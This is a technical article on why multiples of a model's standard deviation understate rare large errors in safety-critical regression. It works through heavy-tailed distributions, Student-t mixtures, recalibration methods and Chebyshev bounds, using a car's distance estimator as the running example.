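# Upper bounds on heavy-tailed prediction errors in safety-critical regression

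## Prediction errors and what an upper bound on them means

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as tomorrow's temperature or the depth of a pixel in a photograph. A regression model takes an input x, such as a few measurements or a camera image, and returns a prediction ŷ of a true value y. The prediction error, or residual, is y − ŷ.

Suppose a car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead ten times a second. If it estimates 30.0 m and the true gap is 29.4 m, the error (the true gap minus the estimate) is −0.6 m, and the car has 0.6 m less room to brake than estimated. Over many hours of driving, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The designers of the braking software must decide how large an error to allow for.

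### Standard deviations and quantiles

The standard deviation, written σ, is the square root of the average squared deviation from the mean. It measures how widely the errors spread, but it does not fix how often an error of a given size occurs. That depends on the shape of the distribution, and the usual assumption is the normal or Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. For errors e with mean zero its density is

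f(e) = exp(−e² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

Because the error is squared in the exponent, the density falls very fast. At 2σ it is 13.5% of its peak, and at 4σ about 0.03%.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so 1% of values lie above the 99% quantile. For the absolute value of a normal error, the 95% quantile is 1.96σ, the 99% quantile is 2.576σ and the 99.9% quantile is 3.291σ. With σ at 0.5 m, these are 0.98 m, 1.29 m and 1.65 m. Half of the errors larger than each quantile are overestimates of the distance and half are underestimates, so an engineer who worries only about overestimates could use the one-sided 99% quantile, 2.326σ.

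### What an error bound is

An error bound is a number B(x), stated before anyone learns the true value, for which

P(|y − ŷ| > B(x)) ≤ δ.

The exceedance probability is the probability that an error is larger than its bound, and δ is the highest exceedance probability the designer will accept. The bound B(x) depends on the input x, so it can be larger in fog or for a vehicle 80 m away. Any number larger than a valid bound is also a valid bound, so the smallest one is the most useful. At each step of a plan, *Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes* (2019) uses the smallest threshold that the error exceeds with less than a chosen probability.

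Knowing a model's average error is much less informative than knowing an upper bound on its error. A model that is wrong by 0.4 m every time has the same mean absolute error as one that is exactly right 99 times in 100 and wrong by 40 m the other time, but only the first is fit to use when driving behind a lorry.

A bound is also weaker than a worst case. The normal distribution gives some probability to errors of every size, so errors can exceed any multiple of σ. If the sensor and the vehicles it tracks both stay within 0 to 200 m, the error has a physical limit of 200 m, but that limit is too large to help decide when to brake. Accepting a small probability δ that the error exceeds the bound makes the bound small enough to use.

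An upper bound for a single δ requires only one point in the tail to be right, not a full predictive distribution. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguishes models that output a single value from models that output a distribution, usually through parameters such as a mean and a variance. A correct distribution gives a bound for every δ, but it has to be correct in the tail, and a distribution that closely fits the middle 95% of the errors can still put the 99.9% quantile in the wrong place.

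The definition is ambiguous because its probability can refer to each situation separately or to all driving taken together. Suppose errors exceed the bound 0.1% of the time in clear weather, which makes up nine-tenths of driving, and 9.1% of the time in rain, which makes up the rest. The overall rate is the stated 1%, but the rate in rain is about nine times that. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn of the same problem with methods that guarantee coverage (the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals) only on average.

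### From a probability to a rate

At ten predictions a second, an exceedance probability of 1% means an error larger than the bound every ten seconds on average. The table shows this calculation for the example, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| δ | Multiple of σ | Bound | Average time between exceedances | Exceedances per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 0.98 m | 2 seconds | 1,800 |
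| 1% | 2.576 | 1.29 m | 10 seconds | 360 |
| 0.1% | 3.291 | 1.65 m | 100 seconds | 36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.891 | 1.95 m | about 17 minutes | 3.6 |
| 1 in 36,000 | 4.19 | 2.10 m | 1 hour | 1 |

The bounds in the third-to-last column grow slowly. Reducing exceedances from one every two seconds to one an hour raises the bound by only 1.12 m. This slow growth is a property of the normal distribution, and everything in the lower rows depends on it.

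Requirements often come as such rates. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) gives the example of automated factory inspection, where fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the plant with a defect. A factory that ships 10,000 products a day would reach that limit with one defective product a day. The car makes 10,000 predictions in under 17 minutes, so the same rate would allow far more frequent errors. Safety targets for vehicles are stricter than this.

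The averages in the table hold whether or not successive errors are related, but the timing of exceedances depends on that relationship. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes a large error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Ten exceedances in a row followed by 99 seconds without any also give a rate of 1%. A single bad estimate might do no harm if the software smooths over it, but a full second of them is more likely to cause harm, and δ alone does not distinguish the two cases.

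Some guarantees directly limit the share of time steps at which the error exceeds the bound. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives one for systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Its method adjusts the bound as errors come in. With high probability over new runs, the share stays below the target δ plus a calibration tolerance and a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. With δ at 1% and an update step of 0.05, that last term is 3.5 percentage points after one minute at ten steps a second, and 0.06 percentage points after an hour.

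### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

So far σ has been a single known number. In practice, a model often outputs its own σ for each prediction, and what that σ covers depends on how the model computes it.

Researchers usually distinguish two sources of error. Noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation that more training examples would not remove. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and whose error usually grows in proportion to the distance. Uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data to determine which function is right, so more data reduces it. For example, a distance estimator trained on very few images of motorcycles has high epistemic uncertainty about them. Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer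 Vision?* that modelling the noise alone will not identify inputs unlike the training data.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between the two a modelling convention, since the same variation can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. If the car cannot detect rain, the extra error in rain is noise, but with a rain sensor the car could learn to predict that error. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, cites recent arguments that the division may be incomplete or even incoherent. The dispute matters less for an error bound, because the gap between the true and predicted distance includes both kinds of error.

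### How a model arrives at its σ

**A variance output.** In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave a neural network a second output for the variance σ², alongside the prediction. Training minimises, summed over the examples,

½ ln σ² + (y − ŷ)² / 2σ²,

which is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution without its constant. Nobody has to label the data with the correct σ. For an error of 1 m, a σ of 0.5 m costs 1.31 and a σ of 1 m costs 0.5, so training pushes σ up where errors are large; the logarithm stops it from growing everywhere. Over many similar inputs the best σ² is the average squared error.

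The learned σ captures noise in the data. Kendall and Gal stress that it does not capture uncertainty about the model, because training produces a single set of weights. Nix and Weigend add that the network learns σ from the errors that occur, so σ is also larger where the fitted function is wrong. This can happen only where there are training examples to reveal the misfit.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Monte Carlo dropout, described in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times. The prediction is the average of the outputs, and the predictive variance is the variance of the outputs plus a noise constant that is the same for every input. The variance of the outputs reflects uncertainty about the model, and Gillis and Trappenberg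 report that it tends to be too small, particularly far from the training data.

The spread of the dropout answers can also be small where the noise is large. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Dropout*, trained networks on densely sampled noisy data and found that the dropout answers lay close together, as they should when the model has plenty of data. They then changed the training objective so that the spread matched the noise. Dropout can therefore measure either source of error, depending on the training objective.

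**Ensembles.** *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks, typically five, from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. The combined variance is the average of the variances, which represents noise, plus the variance of the means, which represents uncertainty about the model. For example, if five networks estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead as 29.55, 29.85, 30.00, 30.15 and 30.45 m, each with a σ of 0.4 m, the average variance is 0.16 m² and the variance of the means is 0.09 m². The total is 0.25 m², so the ensemble's σ is 0.5 m.

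If the networks output only a mean, the ensemble captures uncertainty about the model but not the noise. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles, which take five times as much computation, as the de facto gold standard, though their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. The five outputs together form a mixture of normal distributions. To make quantiles easy to compute, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace this mixture with one normal distribution of the same mean and variance. This loses the shape of the tail, which is a problem for anyone who wants a bound.

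**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process combines the training data with a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the true values at two inputs should resemble each other, to give a normal distribution at every new input. Its standard deviation σ is small near training inputs and grows away from them, which captures uncertainty about the model. Noise is modeled as a separate variance, often a constant. Once the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, σ depends on where the training inputs lie and not on the values observed there, so large errors do not increase it.

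Error bounds from a Gaussian process therefore depend heavily on the choice of kernel. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) warns that badly chosen kernel settings can produce overconfident bounds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares a Gaussian process, an ensemble and a Bayesian network (one whose weights are probability distributions) in a one-dimensional test. Their error bands were similar within the range of the training data and visibly different outside it. Agreement between methods within that range is thus poor evidence that any of them will be right beyond it.

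### Turning σ into a bound

The common last step is to multiply σ by a constant, which can go wrong even within Gaussian-process theory. A bound that must hold at every input at once needs a multiplier that depends on the amount of data and the smoothness of the true function, but practitioners often use a convenient number such as 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines this practice in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries out settings of a system while avoiding unsafe ones. With the substituted number, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and 2,862 of 10,000 simulated runs violated the safety limit.

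The natural way to check a bound on individual predictions is to use the normalised residual, which is the prediction error divided by the model's predicted σ for that prediction. An error of 1 m with a predicted σ of 0.5 m gives a normalised residual of 2. The same error at long range, with a predicted σ of 2 m, gives 0.5. If every σ is correct and the errors are normal, the normalised residuals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of them exceed 2.576 in absolute value.

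In Nix and Weigend's experiment on artificial data with normal noise, 94.6% of 100,000 new errors fell within two stated standard deviations, close to the 95.4% expected from a normal distribution. In their experiment on measurements of a laser's intensity, the share was 94.9% on the training data but only 88.0% on about 24,000 new points, so 12.0% of the new errors were larger than two standard deviations, compared with 4.6% for a normal distribution.

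Part of that gap arises because σ was too small. Only 63.1% of the new errors fell within one σ, compared with 68.3% for a normal distribution. Understating σ uniformly by 10% would explain this shortfall, but if the errors were normal, 92.8% would still fall within two σ, compared with the 88.0% observed. Rescaling σ alone therefore does not correct the bound. The car's 1.29 m bound also assumes normal errors, so its errors may exceed that bound more often than expected if large ones are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

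## What makes a distribution of errors heavy-tailed

The exact definition of a heavy-tailed distribution concerns how fast the probability of an error larger than x falls as x grows. An excess of large errors, such as the one in Nix and Weigend's laser data, does not by itself make a distribution heavy-tailed.

### No exponential bound

The tail of an error X is the probability P(|X| > x). It has an exponential bound if some positive constants c and t satisfy

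P(|X| > x) ≤ c · exp(−tx) for every x ≥ 0.

A distribution of errors X is heavy-tailed if no positive numbers c and t satisfy P(|X| > x) ≤ c · exp(−tx) for every x ≥ 0. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives a short argument that restates this in terms of averages. Suppose the average of exp(t|X|) is a finite number c for some positive t. Errors with absolute value above x contribute at least exp(tx) · P(|X| > x) to that average, so P(|X| > x) is at most c · exp(−tx). For a heavy-tailed distribution, the average is therefore infinite for every positive t.

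The normal distribution is light-tailed, since its tail falls roughly like exp(−x²/2σ²). The Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), is also light-tailed. It produces more large errors than a normal distribution with the same σ, but its tail still decays exponentially. The log-normal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed.

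Heavy-tailed errors tend to overshoot a high level by more than light-tailed ones do. If a normal error exceeds some level, the probability that it exceeds that level by another metre approaches 0 as the level rises. For a Laplace error this probability is constant, and for all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use it approaches 1. In these heavy-tailed distributions, the sum of two independent values also exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one value does, a property that *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) describes. A very large total therefore usually comes from one very large error rather than two moderate ones.

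### Power laws and the tail index

The most important heavy-tailed distributions have a power-law tail. For large x,

P(|X| > x) ≈ C · x^(−a),

where a is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a, which is 8 for an index of 3, and the factor is the same at every level. For a normal distribution, going from 2σ to 4σ divides the probability by about 720, and going from 4σ to 8σ divides it by about 50 billion.

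The tail index determines which averages are finite. The average of |X|^k equals the integral of k · x^(k−1) · P(|X| > x) over all positive x. With a power-law tail of index a, the integrand behaves like x^(k−1−a) for large x, so the integral is finite only if k is less than a. The variance (k = 2) is therefore infinite at an index of 2 or below, and the mean does not exist at 1 or below. Software will still compute a standard deviation from any list of errors, but with an index below 2 the result keeps jumping upwards as data accumulate.

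The Student-t distribution is the usual model for errors of this kind. It is bell-shaped, with density

f(e) ∝ (1 + e²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2),

where s sets the width and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Far from zero the density falls like |e|^(−(ν+1)) and the tail like |e|^(−ν), so the tail index is ν. For ν above 2 the standard deviation is s√(ν/(ν−2)), which is 1.73s for ν = 3. As ν grows, the distribution approaches the normal.

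Not every heavy tail is a power law. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out that the log-normal is heavy-tailed although the average of |X|^k is finite for every k. This is one reason the terminology varies. Some authors use "heavy-tailed" only for distributions with infinite variance, or only for those for which the average of |X|^k is infinite for some k. "Fat-tailed" can mean the same as "heavy-tailed", a power law specifically, or just high kurtosis.

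### Properties that resemble a heavy tail

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the errors after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, σ. It equals 3 for a normal distribution, and excess kurtosis is the amount above 3. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025) reports excess kurtosis between 34 and 176 for its predictions of surface roughness and roundness, and calls the errors heavy-tailed on that basis. This inference is unsafe because a single observation can dominate an average of fourth powers. Among 10,000 otherwise normal errors with a σ of 0.5 m, one error of 12.5 m raises the excess kurtosis to about 34. That error might come from a loose cable that someone has since fixed. A heavy tail is a property of the process that generates the errors, and it implies that more large errors will come, some of them larger than any so far. Sample kurtosis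 can also understate a heavy tail, because it is always finite, even when the errors follow a power law with an index of 4 or below, whose true kurtosis is infinite.

Skewness, or asymmetry, is also distinct from heavy-tailedness. A strongly skewed distribution can be light-tailed, like the exponential, and a symmetric one can be heavy-tailed, like the Student-t. A distribution can also have a heavy tail on only one side. This matters for the car because only overestimates of the gap leave it less room to brake.

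Noise that depends on the input is easy to mistake for a heavy tail. If errors are normal at each distance, with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 m for a vehicle at 10 m and 2 m for one at 100 m, the pooled errors contain more very small and very large values than a normal distribution with the same variance. When a model outputs the correct σ for each input, the errors divided by σ are still normal, and a multiple of σ still works as a bound.

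Finally, "long tail" often refers to the data rather than the errors. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021) uses it for the many rare, difficult scenes in a data set made up mostly of simple ones. The two meanings differ because a model could in principle predict rare scenes well, but they are close in this paper, which ranks scenes by the prediction error of a Kalman filter, a standard method for extrapolating motion.

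### Normal errors with a randomly varying variance

A heavy tail can arise even if every single error is normal. Suppose the variance V differs from one prediction to the next and follows an inverse-gamma distribution, which means that 1/V follows a gamma distribution. Its density, with shape α and scale β, is

p(v) = (β^α / Γ(α)) · v^(−α−1) · exp(−β/v),

where Γ is the gamma function. Given V = v, the error has the normal density (2πv)^(−1/2) · exp(−e²/2v). To get the density of the errors overall, multiply the two and integrate over v:

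f(e) = (β^α / (Γ(α)√(2π))) · ∫ v^(−(α+½)−1) · exp(−(β + e²/2)/v) dv.

The integrand has the form of another inverse-gamma density, with shape α + ½ and scale β + e²/2, but without its constant. The integral is therefore Γ(α+½) / (β + e²/2)^(α+½), and

f(e) = (Γ(α+½) / (Γ(α)√(2πβ))) · (1 + e²/2β)^(−(α+½)).

Setting α = ν/2 and β = νs²/2 turns this into the Student-t density with ν degrees of freedom and width s. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2021) states the same result for several dimensions.

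The heavy tail comes from the variance V. Very large errors occur mostly when V is very large, which happens fairly often when V has an inverse-gamma distribution. If V is exponentially distributed instead, the same calculation gives the Laplace distribution, which is light-tailed. If V is bounded, the errors have a Gaussian tail.

When a model predicts its own σ, the normalised residual is a standard normal variable multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the true variance to the predicted variance. If this ratio follows an inverse-gamma distribution across inputs, the normalised residuals follow a Student-t distribution, even if σ is right on average.

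This pattern appears when a model has little data. Suppose it sets σ² to the mean square of n earlier errors, all normal with the same true variance. The ratio of true to estimated variance is then exactly inverse-gamma, and the normalised residual of a new error is Student-t with ν = n. If a car estimated σ for motorcycles at night from three examples in this way, its normalised residuals there would have a tail index of 3. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) reports that models tend to underestimate the variance where data are sparse. It proposes that the network output the two parameters of an inverse-gamma distribution, which makes the prediction a Student-t.

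Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined nine sets of predictions of chemical and physical properties, whose stated uncertainties had already been corrected to match the errors. Pernot fitted the distribution of a squared Student-t variable, and ν for the normalised residuals ranged from 0.85 to 20. The lowest value comes from the one set that the distribution fitted badly, and the next lowest is 2.7. In seven of the nine sets, ν was higher for the normalised residuals than for the raw errors, for example 4.9 against 1.2. Dividing by the stated σ thus removed part of the tail in those sets, as it should if input-dependent noise caused that part.

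The simple mixture does not fully explain the heavy tails. If the errors were normal with the stated variances, the spread of those variances would determine the ν of the raw errors, but the predicted and observed ν disagreed in all nine sets. Pernot concludes that either the errors were not normal even for a given σ or the stated σ was still wrong.

### Wrong matches, several futures and wrong labels

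Software measures an error by pairing a prediction with a true value, and it can choose the wrong one. If the car estimates the distance to a lorry but the recorded distance is to a motorcycle in between, the error is the gap between the two vehicles, perhaps 20 m, regardless of sensor noise.

Such confusions also occur within a single object. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) found that networks that locate body joints in photographs frequently confused left and right legs. Occlusion and ambiguous labels also caused large errors. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a Student-t distribution fitted the errors better than a normal one for all four networks. For one network, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 6.0 percentage points with the normal distribution and 0.2 with the Student-t. These figures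 exclude the worst matches, because the evaluation counts only detections sufficiently similar to the labelled person. A stricter similarity threshold turns more large errors into missed detections, which makes the measured tail lighter without improving the network.

Klushyn and colleagues trace part of the tail to the training objective, which rewards predictions for being close to the true value. The gradient from an error of u units is proportional to u · exp(−u²/2), so it is about 30,000 times smaller for an error of five units than for an error of one unit, and training hardly corrects the larger error. With squared-error training, the gradient would be five times larger for the five-unit error. When they fine-tuned a network with an objective closer to the squared error, the middle of the distribution came closer to normal but the extremes stayed too heavy, so the objective is not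 the only cause. The same method gave nearly normal errors for the corners of runways seen from landing aircraft, where the geometry varies little and few objects block the view. That system failed in several frames with fog, which differed from the training data, and its uncertainty estimates did not always reflect the failures.

Predicting the future can also produce rare, large errors, because one situation can lead to several outcomes. Suppose the vehicle ahead holds its speed 99% of the time, and otherwise brakes so hard that after two seconds the gap is 16 m smaller. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error assumes a gap 0.16 m smaller. It is almost always wrong by 0.16 m, but one time in a hundred it is wrong by nearly 16 m. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) notes that scoring by average error favours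 models that predict a single path, even though their paths can be unrealistic.

Measured errors in this field split into groups. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the logarithms of the prediction errors of two models on three traffic data sets. The group with the larger errors made up 5.9% to 42.3% of the total. If the logarithm of an error is normally distributed, the error in metres is log-normally distributed, so the fitted model is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, although all its moments are finite.

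The recorded true value may also be wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared the original labels of four image collections with a new, more careful set of labels. In KITTI, a driving data set, 5.5% of the original boxes were out of place, counting only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall. With looser criteria, the share was 18.1%.

Timing causes errors in 3D box labels. A rotating lidar takes about 100 ms per scan, during which a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m, but the label gives one position for one instant. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in ten sequences from each of three data sets. Boxes were up to 2.5 m from their corrected positions, mostly along the direction of travel. The standard deviation in that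 direction was 0.45 to 0.85 m, similar to the 0.5 m assumed for all of the car's errors together. The errors grew with speed, so they depend on the input, and they were skewed forwards in one data set and backwards in the other two. Speed and scan time limit their size, however, so timing alone cannot produce a strictly heavy tail.

### Two cases that strain the definition

Wrong matches and similar faults suggest a simple model, the contaminated normal distribution. Let 99% of errors come from a normal distribution with a σ of 1 and the other 1% from one with a σ of 10. Far out only the wide component matters, and its tail is Gaussian, so the mixture is light-tailed by definition. Its excess kurtosis is nevertheless about 73, and large errors are common:

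| Error larger than | Probability | Factor by which it fell since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 162 | – |
| 10 | 1 in 315 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,200 | 7 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.6 million | 718 |

A power law would give the same factor in every row. Between 5 and 20, the mixture falls about as slowly as a power law with an index of 1 to 3, and the Gaussian decline begins only beyond 20. A test set of 100,000 errors would contain about 45 larger than 20 and probably none larger than 40, so the Gaussian decline would not be visible in it. A designer who needs a bound for a δ of 1 in 1,000 has to deal with the slow part of the tail, whether or not the distribution is formally heavy-tailed.

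Under the usual definition, any error distribution with a maximum is light-tailed, because an exponential with a large enough c lies above its tail everywhere. This includes position errors within an image, which cannot exceed the size of the image. *Modeling Higher-Order Interactions in Sparse and Heavy-Tailed Neural Population Activity* (2023) instead calls a variable between 0 and 1 heavy-tailed if its tail lies above that of a matching exponential distribution throughout that interval.

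For error bounds, it is more useful to know the range over which a power law holds. For example, pixel errors might follow a power law with an index of 2 from 1 pixel up to a cut-off at 1,000. The cut-off lowers the probability of an error above 100 pixels by only 1%, and of one above 500 pixels by 25%. It also makes the variance finite, but errors above 100 pixels, about 1 in 10,000, still contribute a third of the mean squared error. A test set of 3,000 errors will usually contain none of them, so the σ estimated from it will be too low.

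## Why multiples of the standard deviation miss rare large errors

A bound of k standard deviations, such as the car's 2.576σ or 1.29 m for a δ of 1%, depends on three assumptions: the stated σ is right on average, it is right for the particular input, and the errors follow a normal distribution as far into the tails as δ requires. Any one of these can be false even when the other two are true.

### When σ itself is wrong

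If σ is too small by the same factor everywhere, so is the bound. Suppose the car's software states a σ of 0.5 m when the true standard deviation is 0.6 m. Normal errors then exceed the 1.29 m bound 3.2% of the time instead of 1%. They exceed the 2.45 m bound, which is set for a δ of one in a million, 46 times as often as they should. Multiplying both bounds by 1.2 corrects them.

A σ that is right on average can still be wrong in the conditions that matter most. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 m in clear weather, which makes up 90% of driving, and 1.3 m in fog, which makes up the other 10%. The average variance is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 1.69 = 0.25 m², which a constant σ of 0.5 m matches exactly. Yet almost one in three errors in fog exceed 2.58σ, or 1.29 m, compared with fewer than 1 in 50,000 in clear weather.

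For normal errors pooled over such conditions, *Theory of Financial Risk*, a textbook, gives the excess kurtosis as

3 × (average of σ⁴ / (average of σ²)² − 1),

which is zero only if σ never varies. In the fog example it is 11. With the right σ for each condition, the 2.576σ bound is 0.77 m in clear weather and 3.35 m in fog, and both have the intended δ.

### Student-t errors with the right σ

Now suppose σ is right for every input and only the shape is wrong. Let the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, scaled so that its standard deviation is σ. *Theory of Financial Risk* uses this distribution as an example, with density

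f(e) = 2σ³ / (π(e² + σ²)²).

Integrating from −kσ to kσ and subtracting the result from 1 gives the exceedance probability:

P(|e| > kσ) = 1 − (2/π) · [k/(1 + k²) + arctan k].

| k | Bound for the car | Normal errors beyond it | Student-t errors beyond it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 31.7% | 18.2% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.0 m | 4.55% | 4.05% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.5 m | 0.27% | 1.4% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 m | 0.0063% | 0.62% | 97 |
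| 5 | 2.5 m | 0.00006% | 0.32% | 5,650 |

At ten predictions a second, normal errors would exceed 2.5 m about once every 48 hours of driving, while the Student-t errors, with the same σ, exceed it every 31 seconds. Normal errors would exceed the 2.10 m bound once an hour, but the Student-t errors exceed it about 194 times an hour.

For large k the exceedance probability is close to 0.42/k³, so making δ a thousand times smaller makes the bound about ten times larger. For a δ of one in a million the bound must be about 75σ, or 38 m, whereas the normal distribution gives 4.9σ, or 2.45 m. A car 30 m behind a lorry cannot leave room for an overestimate of 38 m, so the correct bound is not useful in practice either.

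Using a larger k as a standard precaution does not solve the problem, because the right k depends on the tail index. For a δ of one in a million, the bound must be about 22σ for Student-t errors with ν = 5 and 9.4σ for those with ν = 10.

Below about 2.1σ, the normal bound is slightly too wide. Both distributions have the same variance, but the Student-t has more probability near zero and in the tails, and less in between. A bound of 1.96σ therefore covers 95.7% of the Student-t errors instead of 95%. An engineer who checks only the 95% bound will find the model a little cautious, even though errors exceed the 99% bound twice as often as they should.

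### Safe at 99% and far short at 99.9%

The normal bound fails more abruptly for the contaminated normal distribution, in which 99% of errors have a σ of 1 and the other 1% have a σ of 10. The overall standard deviation is √1.99, or 1.41. For a δ of 1%, the normal bound is 2.576 × 1.41 = 3.6, which is safe because the true 99% quantile of the absolute error is 3.0. For a δ of 0.1%, the normal bound is 4.6, but the true 99.9% quantile is 16.4. Scaled to the car's overall σ of 0.5 m, the bound is 1.65 m and the true quantile is 5.8 m.

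Almost every error beyond about 4 comes from the wide component, and a small increase in the bound barely reduces the share of those errors that exceed it. Raising the bound from 3.6 to 4.6 lowers the exceedance probability only from 0.74% to 0.64%. Lowering the probability to 0.1% requires a bound that only a tenth of the wide component's errors exceed.

Small samples can easily miss such a component. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) fitted a normal distribution to 60 errors in the distances that vehicles travelled, and used it to derive the error in the spacing between two vehicles. The corresponding speed errors passed a test of normality based on skewness and kurtosis. If 1% of errors came from a much wider distribution, more than half of all samples of 60 would contain none of them. Passing the test is reasonable evidence about typical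 errors, but it cannot support a bound for a δ of 1 in 1,000.

### The central limit theorem

The usual argument for assuming that errors are normally distributed is the central limit theorem. The sum of independent quantities with finite variance approaches a normal distribution as their number grows, even if none of them is normal. If a distance error is the sum of many small effects, such as pixel noise, vibration and slight miscalibration, it should be close to normal.

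The theorem requires that no single effect dominate the sum. When the software measures the distance to the wrong vehicle, one effect contributes 20 m and the others a few centimetres. The theorem also requires the effects to be nearly independent, so averaging ten successive estimates reduces the error less than it seems to. If the software follows the wrong vehicle for all ten frames, the average is as wrong as each estimate.

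Even when an error really is a sum of many independent effects, the tails are the last part to become normal. *Theory of Financial Risk* works this out for N independent Student-t terms with ν = 3. The normal approximation holds out to roughly √(ln N) standard deviations of the sum. With a million terms, that is only three or four. Farther out the sum keeps a power-law tail with an index of 3, and its exceedance probability is about N times that of a single term. In standard deviations of the sum, this is

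P(|sum| > u standard deviations) ≈ 0.42 / (√N · u³).

For a δ of one in a million, a sum of 100 such effects still needs a bound of about 35 standard deviations, and a sum of a million needs more than 7. A normal distribution needs 4.9.

*Refining the Central Limit Theorem Approximation via Extreme Value Theory* (2018) points out that the normal approximation to a sum of n terms is poor unless the largest term is much smaller than √n. With a tail index of 3, the largest term grows like n^(1/3), so its ratio to √n shrinks only like n^(−1/6), and halving that ratio takes 64 times as many terms.

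Burov (2026), in *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*, derives an approximation that covers both the centre and the tail. It treats one term exactly and replaces the other N − 1 by a normal variable. Since any of the N terms can be the exact one, the result counts the normal part too often, and a second expression removes the excess:

density of the sum ≈ N · (p ∗ G_(N−1)) − (N − 1) · G_N.

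Here p is the density of one term, G_m is the normal density with the mean and variance of m terms, and ∗ denotes convolution, which gives the density of a sum. For 100 terms with a tail index of 3, this formula follows the exact distribution in the centre and the tail, with its largest errors in between. Burov also tested terms whose density falls like exp(−√|x|), a heavy tail lighter than any power law. For a sum of 50 such terms, the normal approximation again fell too fast in the tail, so it can also fail when the tail is not a power law.

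### Rescaling σ

Another reply is to correct σ using held-out data. The method called σ scaling, described in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021), multiplies every stated σ by one factor s. With z for the normalised residuals of m held-out predictions, s minimises

m · ln s + (1/2s²) · Σz².

Setting the derivative to zero gives s² = Σz²/m, so s is the root mean square of the normalised residuals. Multiplying σ by s corrects a σ that is too small everywhere, but it does not change the shape of the assumed distribution. In the Student-t example σ is already right, so with enough data s is close to 1 and the bounds barely change.

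No single factor on σ would correct the normal bound at every δ. For those errors, the factor would have to be 0.94 at a δ of 5%, 1.3 at 1%, 2.3 at 0.1% and 15 at one in a million. Using the factor that is right at 1% would give a one-in-a-million bound of 6.4σ, which the errors exceed about 1,600 times too often.

*Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) replaces σ with aσ + b, where a and b are fitted constants. This can correct small and large values of σ by different proportions, which helps when σ is wrong for particular inputs. The fit still assumes that the errors are normal. Six of the nine data sets that Pernot later examined came from this work, including the one whose normalised residuals had a tail index of 2.7.

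Pernot attributes this to fitting a normal likelihood, which constrains the average squared residual but no higher moments. Pernot also examined another 33 data sets on material properties, all with calibrated σ. Only two had normalised residuals compatible with a normal distribution, according to a measure that compares the mean and median of the squared residuals.

### Bounds that hold for almost any shape

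A designer who doubts that the errors are normally distributed can use Chebyshev's inequality, which requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. Errors more than kσ from the mean have squared deviations above k²σ². If they make up a share P of all errors, they contribute at least P · k²σ² to the variance. The whole variance is σ², so P is at most 1/k². For a δ of 1%, this gives a bound of 10σ, or 5 m for the car.

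Chebyshev's inequality requires a finite variance and the true σ. For normalised residuals, the same argument requires only that their mean square be at most 1, so the bound can hold even when σ is wrong for particular inputs. In that case, δ limits how often errors exceed the bound across all driving, and errors in fog may exceed it more often.

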